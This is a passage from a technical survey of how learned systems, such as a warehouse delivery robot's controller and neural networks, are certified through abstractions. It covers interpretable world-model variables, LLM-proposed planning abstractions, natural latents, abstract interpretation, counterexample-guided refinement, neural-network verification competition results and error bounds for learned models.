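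Rosas and colleagues describe models that can run in reverse. The tester sets the final state to "collision" and draws the earlier states one at a time, which can reveal where the run became dangerous. This requires that the previous state depend only on the next state and the action between them. The record of colours in the card example fails this condition because it restarts at every shuffle, and stepping back over a shuffle would require knowing how many cards the robot had turned before it. If the robot could move the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling, every action would have an exact inverse, and a model of the card order could run backwards. When the condition fails, the tester can still use Bayes' rule to work out the likely earlier states from a record of actions and outcomes.

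### Writing variables by hand, or tying them to physics

The most direct way to get readable variables is to write them by hand, starting from the words in the specification. For example, "Never collide with a worker" requires a collision state. The certifier then tests the chosen relation and splits a state wherever the test fails. This works for small systems, but Banihashemi and colleagues call it costly and slow. They also point out that the theory of sound abstraction provides conditions for checking a description but not a method for finding one. The writer must also think of everything relevant, such as the forklifts in the shortcut.

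For a robot that sees through a camera, hand-written variables must also be linked to the pixels. Learned world models use an encoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. A second network predicts how the latent state changes, and a decoder turns the latent state back into an image. The individual numbers usually have no meaning on their own, because training spreads a quantity such as speed across many of them. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to prevent this.

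Their first principle is to divide the latent state into parts with separate jobs, such as the vehicle's own motion, its interactions with others, and everything else in the scene. The second is to make the encoder respond correctly to known changes in the image. If *f* changes the image and *g* is the matching change to the latent state, then for every image *x*:

enc(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(enc(*x*))

Moving a spacecraft sideways in the image should move its latent position by the same distance, and a change that doesn't matter should leave the latent state unchanged. These requirements have the same form as the rule φ(*f*(*x*)) = *F*(φ(*x*)), except that *f* is a change to the picture instead of a step in time. An engineer has to decide which changes matter for the task. A car's normal controller might ignore the sky, while a backup controller for bad weather needs it.

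The third principle is to train on whatever labels exist, including rough ones. If nobody has measured a vehicle's exact position, training can still use a range of possible positions and the fact that positions change smoothly. The fourth is to split the generated image into regions and give each its own small decoder, so that a verifier could analyse the decoders separately.

Peper and colleagues tried each principle on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The first reduced the error in predicted physical states over longer horizons, and the second and third reduced it at every horizon they tested. Applying the fourth, by splitting the decoder, cut the spacecraft decoder from 360,773 parameters to 78,101 but lowered a standard measure of image similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match, from 0.87 to 0.63. Peper and colleagues describe the quality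 as comparable, which is fair for the cart (0.997 against 0.996) but not for the spacecraft. They also gave the split decoders the exact physical state, while the original decoder used learned latent values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting. They did not measure whether verification became easier.

The labels also cover only part of the latent state. In the baseline model for the first three experiments, this state has 64 numbers, and training ties only the first few to physical quantities. The others may carry information that affects the predictions, so a certificate that refers only to the labelled numbers would need separate evidence that the rest don't matter. Even for the labelled numbers, training only makes the average error on the training images small, which does not bound the error on a new image. A proof faces further problems if the encoder loses safety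 information altogether.

### Letting a language model propose the description

Language models have learned many of the concepts people use, so they can suggest readable variables with little effort. Banihashemi and colleagues tested this on planning problems. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a detailed set of actions with their preconditions and effects, plus a sentence stating the abstraction's purpose, and asked for a simpler planning problem. They ran each answer through a syntax checker and an automatic planner, and human experts then compared it with an engineer's abstraction.

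The study ran each of its 35 examples five times. The table gives the range of average scores for the changes each abstraction required. The second row uses results from prompts that included a worked example.

| What the model had to do | Example | Number of examples | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a detail | Remove the view from a hotel room | 10 | 97–100% |
| Merge alternative actions | "Book hotel" and "book Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 8 | 87–100% |
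| Merge a sequence of actions | "Enter username" and "enter password" become "log in" | 11 | 48–100% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Teaching in a hall or online, with the preparations for each, becomes "teach workshop" | 6 | 44–70% |

Many of the mistakes were in the facts that describe the state, more than in the actions. The model often failed to combine several detailed facts into one high-level fact. Some errors would have passed any syntax check. In a food-delivery example, the model merged four steps into a single "pick up and deliver" action, but the experts wanted two actions. The model's explanation was also sometimes inconsistent with its answer.

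Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but high scores from experts don't prove that an abstraction is sound. Banihashemi and colleagues did not formally check that any of the abstractions were sound, and they did not ask the model for the map between the two levels, which such a check needs. They expect that, with a map, existing model-checking techniques could check soundness, because each problem has finitely many objects and a complete starting state. A language model could then propose both the description and the map, and a wrong proposal would waste time without threatening safety. The checker would still accept a sound description that left out what people care about. To prevent this, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest stating the description's purpose as formal constraints on the map, for example that booking either a hotel or an Airbnb must count as having booked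 accommodation.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

All these methods get their concepts from people or from text that people wrote. The researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the environment itself supplies many concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the idea, describes natural abstractions as fairly simple summaries that are useful for prediction and that a wide variety of minds should converge on.

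The case that different minds form similar concepts starts with how easily people understand each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a word from a handful of examples. This would be impossible if they had to consider every way of dividing up the world, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks also contain many features that people can recognise, and engineers can sometimes graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

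*Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building a readable world model, also argues that the world divides into levels that are simple given the levels below. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand biology by moving from cells to tissues to organs, and an economy by moving from firms to markets, which they could not do without such levels. A program that compresses a large and varied body of data should find the same levels, because storing a shared fact once takes less space than repeating it for every part. The plan proposes measuring size as the length of a description in a language people can read, such as Python, so that the shortest description also explains its own terms.

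This is compatible with the result about negative probabilities because the two use different measures of size. Rosas and colleagues count states, while the plan uses the length of the program that defines them, and a short program can define a huge number of states. The shortest program may still be hard to read. According to the plan, it will probably have some of the clutter that programmers produce when they compete to write the shortest code.

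### What Wentworth and Lorell prove

Wentworth and Lorell consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these predictions with different hidden variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. This would mean that anyone who knew Bob's variable could translate it into hers. Two conditions matter:

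- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. An observer can determine the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

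Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if Bob's variable also satisfies mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when Λ is a natural latent. Because Bob's variable satisfies mediation, it must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Λ is a natural latent, either part alone determines it, so it belongs to what they have in common and Bob's variable determines it too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, Λ must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is redundancy.

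The result tolerates small errors. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within ε₂ bits, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is the side that came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, so the bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits.

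Natural latents do not always exist. Take two yes-or-no sensors, each equally likely to give either answer, that agree 90 percent of the time. Every combination of readings can occur, so the only facts that follow with certainty from each reading separately are those that are always true, and they can't explain why the sensors usually agree. The ε-transducer avoids this difficulty because its state, which can be computed from the past and separates the past from the future, doesn't also have to be computable from the future.

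### Objections and evidence

In their 2023 critique *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, that the existing theorems mostly concerned infinite systems, and that there were few experiments. The 2025 theorems apply to finite systems and come with explicit error bounds, which answers much of the second objection. The first still stands, since the theorems assume that Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂. Wentworth answers that physics supplies the division, because nearby things interact and distant ones mostly don't. But physicists also use variables such as a centre of mass, which combine particles that are far apart. The gas example also requires a choice of scale, since a chunk of only a few molecules would not reveal the temperature.

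There is still little experimental evidence for the hypothesis. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the topic full-time, and most of the results it lists are theoretical. Similarities between people and language models are also weak evidence. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate the compressed picture of the world in human writing, not the world itself. If so, they would share human concepts even if the environment favoured no particular ones. A better test would use systems that learned from sensor data without human text or labels. People also disagree about some concepts. *Convergence of abstractions* mentions disputes over whether a colour is blue or green, and over what "freedom" requires in a particular situation. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for "temperature"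 or "collision" than for the ethical terms that some specifications need.

### What the hypothesis would change for certification

If capable learners did converge on natural latents, a certifier could use them as the variables of the description and expect any network that predicts the environment well to represent them. Retraining the network would change the state map, but the description and the proofs about it could stay the same. Certifiers could also use the same variables to compare explanations of different networks.

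They would still have to find and certify each state map, because the theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. The theorem also assumes that both observers make the same predictions, and a network that has never seen the forklifts in the shortcut will not predict what happens there. The error bound is also an average, so an uncertainty of 0.01 bits could describe a translation that is perfect in 99 percent of cases and no better than a coin flip in the other 1 percent, which might include all the dangerous ones. In the coin example, most of the 0.058 bits comes from the few coins that are nearly fair.

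A natural latent can also leave out a variable that the specification depends on. Suppose two cameras watch the aisle, and both detect when a worker is near, but only one detects which way the worker is facing. The direction fails the redundancy condition, so the natural latent for the two cameras is just "near a worker". Yet in the earlier example the robot was twice as likely to hit a worker who had turned away. A certifier would have to notice this and add the direction by hand.

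## Proving that a description covers everything the system can do

A program can check a sound abstraction of the six-state warehouse one arrow at a time, but a proof about a neural network has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) set out the standard method for doing this in ordinary programs, and many neural network verifiers now use some form of it.

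### Replacing sets with simple shapes

Abstract interpretation replaces each set of possible values with a simple shape that contains it, such as an interval. It also replaces each operation with a version that works on shapes, called an abstract transformer. A transformer may add results that can't occur, but it must never lose one that can. Write γ(*a*) for the set of values that a shape *a* stands for, *f* for the operation and *f*♯ for its transformer. The transformer is sound if, for every shape *a*:

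*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*a*))

If every transformer is sound, running them one after another gives a final shape that contains every possible output. If the specification permits everything in that shape, the network meets the specification.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, that computes

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. At most one of the two terms can be positive, so the network returns the distance between its inputs, and its largest output is 1.

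Intervals give a looser bound. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. To reach 2, *x*₁ would have to exceed *x*₂ by 1 while *x*₂ exceeded *x*₁ by 1, which is impossible. The calculation can't rule this out because it stores a separate range for each neuron and does not record that one difference is the negative of the other. A verifier using intervals would therefore fail to prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though it does.

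Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the first difference lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0. The second ReLU is then 0, so the sum is at most 1. The other case gives the same bound with the inputs swapped. Since every input falls into one of the two cases, the output never exceeds 1.

A richer shape works too. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, compare intervals with methods that keep track of how neurons relate to each other. One of these, DeepPoly, bounds each neuron above and below by weighted sums of other neurons. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two terms of the example gives

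(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. Another method, DeepZ, uses zonotopes, which are shapes described by a centre and a set of shared variables that each shift the values of several neurons at once. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exact rule for passing a zonotope through a layer of weighted sums. Zonotopes lose precision only at operations such as ReLU, and only when the input could be either positive or negative.

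Computing these relations takes time and memory. Singh and colleagues wrote a program that works out in advance which parts of the calculation depend only on the network's architecture, so it doesn't have to repeat them for every set of inputs. They used it to run DeepPoly on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network that any of the older DeepPoly programs in their comparison could finish had about 968,000. A program that finishes has computed bounds, but they may be too loose to prove anything.

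Unlike a network, which stops after a fixed number of layers, a controller may run forever, so abstract interpretation looks for a shape that another step no longer enlarges. If *x* starts between 0 and 1 and each step halves it, the interval [0, 1] contains every later value. If each step adds 1 instead, the interval grows to [0, 2], then [0, 3], and so on without end. Cousot and Cousot give ways to cut such a sequence short, such as jumping straight to "0 or more". The jump is sound, but it can lose an upper limit that the specification needs.

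Some false alarms are unavoidable. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field, explains that no tool for programs in general can always finish, catch every fault and raise no false alarms, because the underlying problem is undecidable. For particular families of programs, though, industry uses tools that raise very few false alarms.

### Refining the description where it fails

When a sound abstraction fails a check, the certifier could make the whole description more detailed, but it is usually cheaper to add detail only where the failure came from. Edmund Clarke and colleagues published the best-known procedure for this in 2000, under the name counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

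1. Check the description against the specification. If it passes, stop, because the system meets the specification too.
2. If it fails, take the counterexample and replay it on the low-level system. If the system can follow it all the way, stop and report a real fault.
3. Otherwise, find the description state where the replay got stuck. It must contain low-level states that the replay can reach and others from which the next step is possible. Split the state to separate them.
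4. Return to step 1 with the new description.

The delivery robot needs a slightly different version because its specification limits a probability. With a limit of 0.15, the interval model fails the check because its upper bound, 1/6, is higher. The counterexample is a choice of probabilities instead of a single run. It sets the risk to 0.2 on every visit to "near a worker".

That risk applies only to workers who have turned away. If the aisle in the six-state model leads only to workers who face the robot, the counterexample is false, and the procedure splits "near a worker" by the direction the worker faces. In the new description, the aisle leads only to the safer of the two states, so the collision probability is 1/11, which is within the limit. If the aisle led only to workers who had turned away, the replay would succeed and the robot would really break the limit.

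The procedure can also stop before the description is exact. The earlier bound of 0.138 is enough to prove the limit of 0.15, so the description doesn't need to separate the two ends of the aisle. That bound relied only on a cap of 60 percent on the share of workers who have turned away. If the limit were 0.13, the procedure would have to continue.

The loop always ends for a finite system, at worst after splitting every group into single states, but it may go on forever for an infinite one.

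Verifiers for neural networks combine the same kind of splitting with the bounds described above. They first compute bounds for the whole set of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, they split the problem and recompute them for each part, a method called branch and bound. One option is to split the inputs. In the two-input example, halving the range of *x*₁ alone lowers the interval bound from 2 to 1.5, and halving both ranges lowers it to 1. This is practical for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu aircraft controller, but halving the range of every input of an image classifier with 150,528 inputs would create 2 to the power of 150,528 cases.

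The other option is to split into cases by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Once every sign is fixed, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum, so this method always reaches an exact answer eventually. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of signs. The method is useful only because good bounds let it settle most of those patterns in large batches.

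Ladner and colleagues report results from the 2026 competition that suggest how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds splitting and several other refinements, proved 139 and found counterexamples to the remaining 47.

### Systems that change continuously

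Positions and speeds take continuous values, and two nearby positions seldom lead to exactly the same future, so an exact bisimulation would treat nearly all of them as distinct. An approximate bisimulation allows a tolerance ε and pairs states whose observed values differ by at most ε. Whenever one state in a pair can take a step, the other must have a step such that the two resulting states are also paired.

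Suppose a system replaces its value *x* with 0.5*x* at every step. The description's value, *s*, must be a multiple of 0.2, so the description halves *s* and rounds the result to the nearest multiple, which changes it by at most 0.1. If *x* and *s* differ by at most 0.2 before a step, halving reduces the difference to at most 0.1 and rounding adds at most another 0.1, so they still differ by at most 0.2 after the step. They differ by at most 0.1 at the start, so the difference never exceeds 0.2.

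To prove that *x* stays below 1, the certifier now checks that *s* stays below 0.8. Any run that passes this stricter test also passes the original, because *x* is at most 0.2 larger than *s*. If the specification instead requires the system to reach some range of values, the certifier narrows that range by 0.2 at each end.

Failing the tightened test doesn't prove a violation. If *x* starts at 0.84, the description starts at 0.8 and fails at once, although *x* only shrinks from there. The certifier can prove a violation only if *s* reaches 1.2. If the highest value of *s* is between 0.8 and 1.2, the certifier can't tell from the description whether there is a violation, and Abate recommends refining the description to reduce the error. With multiples of 0.1, the total error falls to 0.1, the test becomes "stay below 0.9", and the run that starts at 0.84 passes.

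The example works because the system itself shrinks errors. If each step multiplies differences by a factor *L* below 1 and rounding adds at most *r*, the total error is at most

*r*/(1 − *L*)

For *L* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, this is 0.2. For *L* = 0.9 and the same *r*, it is 1, and "stay below 1" becomes "stay below 0", which is useless. If *L* is 1, as for a robot that drifts without correcting its course, the errors add up, so a guarantee can cover only a limited number of steps. A certificate that gives the rounding error per step but not *L* therefore leaves the error over a whole run unknown.

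Finer grids also quickly require much more computation. A grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 has 11 points for one variable and about 1.8 million for six. Halving the step raises the six-variable total to about 86 million.

### Learning the description and then proving it

Instead of laying a grid over the whole space, a computer can learn a description with more detail where the system needs it. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this for systems given by differential equations, which state how fast each variable changes in each state. They train a small ReLU network *N* to imitate the equation *f*, and then prove that over a chosen region *X*:

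‖*f*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε

The description is the network plus an arbitrary push of size at most ε at every moment. (If the original system already has unpredictable disturbances of size up to δ, the network's own error may be at most ε − δ.)

The soundness proof is short. Along any path that the real system can take within *X*, its rate of change differs from the rate that *N* gives by at most ε at each moment. The description allows this difference as a push, and adding it makes the description follow the same path. Every such path is therefore also a path of the description, so if no path of the description reaches a bad state, none of the system's can.

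A small case shows what the network does. Let *x* lie between 0 and 1 and grow at the rate *x*². The network

*N*(*x*) = 0.5 ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 0.5) − 1/32

consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0.5, and its error is never more than 1/32. At *x* = 0.75 the true rate is 0.5625 and the network gives 0.59375, so a push of −1/32 makes up the difference. The best single straight line would have an error of 1/8.

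Two programs, a learner and a certifier, work together to find such a network. The learner trains *N* on sample points. The certifier then searches all of *X* for a point where the error is larger than ε, using a solver that works on formulas instead of testing points one by one. If it finds such a point, the learner adds it and some of its neighbours to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that there is none, the loop ends. Training doesn't have to be guaranteed to succeed, because a badly trained network fails the certifier's check.

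A ReLU network divides the space into regions and follows a linear rule in each, so Abate and colleagues could pass their descriptions to SpaceEx, an existing verifier for such systems. They tested this method on six models and compared it with Flow\*, an established tool that works on the original equations. Flow\* was much faster on a jet engine model (1.3 seconds against 215) and a steam governor (62 against 219). On a third model, its error grew out of control before the end of the run, while the new method produced a proof in 308 seconds. The other three models have rates of change that can vary infinitely steeply, which Flow\* couldn't handle. The new method proved each of them safe in under a minute.

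These problems are very small. The networks had at most 28 hidden neurons and divided the space into at most 32 regions, and certification took most of the time. More regions reduce the error but make the later safety check harder. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) studies this trade-off and adds two alternatives, one with a constant rate in each region and one with curved rules. Because the certifier also needs the equation *f*, the method can simplify an engineer's model of a robot but can't show that the model matches the real robot.

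The same combination of learning and checking can produce exact relations for programs. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) trains a classifier that sorts a program's infinitely many states into a few groups, and a verifier checks that the groups form a bisimulation. To keep the number of groups small, the method ignores steps that stay within a group. This could hide the fact that a program stays in one group forever, so the method also learns to assign each state a number, which must decrease with every such step. This version requires programs with discrete states and only one possible next step from each state.

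Computing a bisimulation first can save time when there are several specifications to check. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) compares a later version of the method with T2, an existing verification tool. On one program, T2 took 5 to 150 times as long, depending on the formula. On another, T2 was faster for two of the four formulas.

### Shrinking a network by merging neurons

The low-level system can also be a trained network, with a smaller network as its description. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) build the smaller network by removing neurons with similar ranges and adding their possible effect to the next layer as an interval.

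Suppose that an output neuron computes *y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ + 3*h*₃. Over the inputs of interest, *h*₁ lies between 0.50 and 0.52, and *h*₂ between 0.50 and 0.54. Together the first two terms contribute at least 2 × 0.50 − 0.54 = 0.46 and at most 2 × 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.54. The smaller network drops both neurons and computes

*y* = 3*h*₃ + [0.46, 0.54]

For each chosen input, the smaller network returns a range that contains the original network's output. If no range includes a forbidden value, the original network is safe for those inputs. Removing neurons introduces an uncertainty of 0.08, which grows with the removed neurons' ranges and weights. The smaller network can't replace the original on other inputs, because the output ranges hold only for the chosen ones.

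A complete certificate must cover both the smaller network and the merging that produced it. Tools that write out checkable proofs did not support merging, so users had to trust the program that did it. Elboher and colleagues propose a separate proof for each part. A verifier called Marabou can already prove that the smaller network meets the specification, after a small change of format. Marabou expects fixed numbers where the smaller network has intervals, so each interval is replaced with either a pair of inequalities or an extra input confined to that range.

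The other proof shows that merging lost no behaviour. Layer by layer, a checker confirms that the remaining weights are copies of the originals and that the new interval equals the removed neurons' ranges multiplied by their weights. The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic of a merge, not find a good one, so it can be a small, slow program that calculates without rounding.

The two proofs fit into a refinement loop. A fast verifier that doesn't produce proofs first tests the smaller network. If it finds a counterexample that doesn't hold for the original network, the loop undoes some of the merging and tries again. The loop produces the two proofs only after the verifier reports success, which saves generating proofs for failed attempts.

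Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested this work in progress. They expect shorter proofs because the networks are smaller, which is plausible, since Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But merging also loosens the bounds, which can make a verifier split more often and so lengthen the proof. Experiments are needed to tell whether the proofs are shorter.

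### What verifiers can handle today

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The difficulty of a problem depends on much more than the size of the network:

| Network | Parameters | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
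| Taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet the winning tool left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and each kind needs its own bounds. The proposers also made the set harder by removing problems that a simple method could prove. For each problem, a tool had 100 seconds to determine whether the classification of a single image stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range. A proof therefore covers only small changes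 to one image. The same limits apply to anyone who uses a verifier to compare a model with a circuit or a replacement network that is supposed to explain it.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but some questions about it can still take too long to answer. One set of problems uses six image classifiers trained for this purpose. The proposer of the set ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about the classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5 percent timed out. For one classifier, 14 percent did.

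A tool can also score well even if some of its reported proofs are wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The proposers had filtered out nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time without proving anything would probably have scored just as well. ACT may have found a better method, but these results can't show it. The organisers also counted ten of its answers to other problems as wrong.

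SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, answered all 60 taxiing-aircraft problems and received the same full marks as the winner. The range of outputs it finds lies inside the true range, so it can miss a violation. Its maker describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so in a certificate they would count as test results.

Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool accounted for 955 of these answers because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. False reports that a property holds are harder to catch, because they are discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample or the problem's author knew the answer in advance. Two of the benchmarks exist to catch them. According to Ladner and colleagues, a long-term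 goal is to require every tool to supply a checkable proof with each report that a property holds.

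## Bounding the error of a learned world model

To prove that a small network imitates a differential equation, a certifier needs the equation, but nobody has one for a warehouse full of people. An operator can only run a robot there, record what happens, and learn a model from the records. A verifier can still check that model, but the verifier's result must include an error term, which the operator also has to estimate from samples.

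The error depends on the robot's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that scores each step.

### How one-step errors add up

A learned model can be wrong about rewards and about what happens next. The encoder φ serves as the state map. The reward error in state *x* under action *a* is the gap between the real reward and the reward the model gives for φ(*x*) and *a*. The transition error is the difference between the distribution over next latent states that results when the real system takes a step from *x* and the result is encoded, and the distribution the model predicts from φ(*x*). If the rule φ(*f*(*x*)) = *F*(φ(*x*)) held exactly, the transition error would be zero.

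The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Suppose a robot near a worker collides with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to the aisle, while the model gives a collision probability of 0.15. The total variation is 0.05. The reward loss and the transition loss are the averages of the reward error and the transition error over the states and actions the robot encounters. In the rest of this section, *L* denotes the transition loss.

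Suppose first that the transition error is at most 0.001 in every state, and imagine running the warehouse and the model side by side. Two distributions that differ by 0.001 in total variation can be sampled together so that the samples match 99.9 percent of the time. As long as the two runs have matched so far, their next states can therefore be drawn to match with probability at least 0.999. Over 100 steps, the chance that the runs ever diverge is at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, which is close to the simpler bound of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A collision within 100 steps can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs have diverged, so the model's probability of a collision is off by at most 0.1.

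The error can actually grow with the number of steps. If collisions were impossible in the warehouse but the model assigned them a 0.1 percent probability at every step, its probability of a collision over 100 steps would be 9.5 percent instead of zero.

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which multiplies the weight of an event by γ for every step of delay. For probabilities, this is the same as assuming that the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, a run then lasts about 100 steps on average. Write *e* for the average gap between the real discounted probability of an event and the model's. A gap now comes either from an error in the next transition or from a gap that already exists in the next state, so

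*e* ≤ γ(*L* + *e*), and therefore *e* ≤ γ*L*/(1 − γ)

With *L* = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.099. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) prove the bound in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* for the average over the states that a policy visits in the long run. The same *e* can appear on both sides because, in the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one.

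This bound applies to an average over visited states, but people usually want the probability from the state where a run starts. To get a bound for one particular state, Delgrange and colleagues divide the average bound by the share of time the policy spends there. If every run lasts 100 steps, the robot spends 1 percent of its time in the starting state, so the average bound of 0.099 becomes 9.9, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The side-by-side argument gives a bound of 0.1 from the starting state, because an average error of 0.001 per step adds up to an expected 0.1 over a run of 100 steps.

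Discounting also gives little weight to late failures. With a discount factor of 0.99, an event at step 300 has a weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so a robot that always crashes at step 300 has a discounted crash probability of only 5 percent. Readers of such a certificate should check whether its "failure probability" is discounted, and by how much.

Errors in total reward can be much larger. If rewards lie in a range of width 1, the total discounted reward lies in a range of width 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. One wrong transition can change the total by up to 100, and it can occur at any of about 100 steps in the run, so a transition error of 0.001 can shift the expected total by about 10. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, separate this error, which grows with 1/(1 − γ)², from the error of merging unlike states. The merging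 error grows only with 1/(1 − γ), provided that the difference between states is measured by its effect on future reward. They use these bounds to motivate the design of a planner but do not estimate either error.

### Measuring how different two states are

An exact bisimulation either merges two states or keeps them apart, and in the warehouse one small difference in risk forced all six states apart. A bisimulation metric instead gives every pair of states a distance, which is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. In the version for labelled states, two states with different labels, such as "collision" and "clear", are at distance 1. For two states with the same label,

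*d*(*x*, *y*) = γ · *W*(*x*, *y*)

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over their next states. It is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, of the probability moved between states multiplied by the distance *d* between them. The definition therefore has *d* on both sides. For a small system, a program can compute *d* by starting with all distances at zero and applying the definition repeatedly. The values converge to a unique solution because γ is below 1.

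Take the version of the warehouse in which the robot has a 0.1 probability of hitting a worker who faces it and a 0.2 probability of hitting one who has turned away. Otherwise it returns to the near end of the aisle. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.1 of probability from "clear" to "collision", and each unit moved counts as 1. The two worker states are therefore 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 apart.

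From either end of the aisle, the robot stays where it is with probability 0.6, delivers with probability 0.2 and meets a worker with probability 0.2. At the near end the worker always faces it, and at the far end the worker has always turned away. The distance *d* between the two ends then satisfies

*d* = 0.99 × (0.6*d* + 0.2 × 0.099)

which gives about 0.048. The actual discounted collision probabilities from the two ends are 0.085 and 0.130, a difference of 0.044. A certifier who can tolerate an error of 0.05 can treat the two ends as one state, although the exact test would forbid it.

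The metric equals the largest difference between the two states on any property that a certain logic can express, so a bound on the metric limits the difference on all of those properties at once. They include the discounted probability of reaching a goal, and of reaching it without passing through danger. Nobody can compute the metric directly for continuous states, but Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average distance between a real state and its latent state is also at most γ*L*/(1 − γ), so an operator can bound that average by estimating the transition loss.

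Other researchers use the metric only to train better models. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) starts from image features that change when the background changes, and trains a second encoder to map states close together if they lead to similar futures. The planner then works better with new backgrounds and moving distractors, using a latent state up to ten times smaller. Mapping every image to the same point would satisfy the training rule perfectly, so the paper adds a term that keeps the points spread out.

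They also leave rewards out of the distance. That suits a planner that will get its task later, but it would be dangerous in a certificate. If a robot can injure someone and drive on as before, its future movements are the same as if the aisle had been clear, so only a label or a reward can separate the two states.

### Learning a model that a verifier can read

Delgrange and colleagues combine these ideas into a procedure that needs no equations:

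1. Train a policy with any reinforcement learning method.
2. Run it, and use the records to train an encoder that turns each state into a short string of bits. At the same time, train a model of how the bits change and a "distilled" policy, which imitates the original but sees only the bits.
3. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and estimate the losses.
4. Give the latent model and the distilled policy to a model checker, a verifier for systems with finitely many states.
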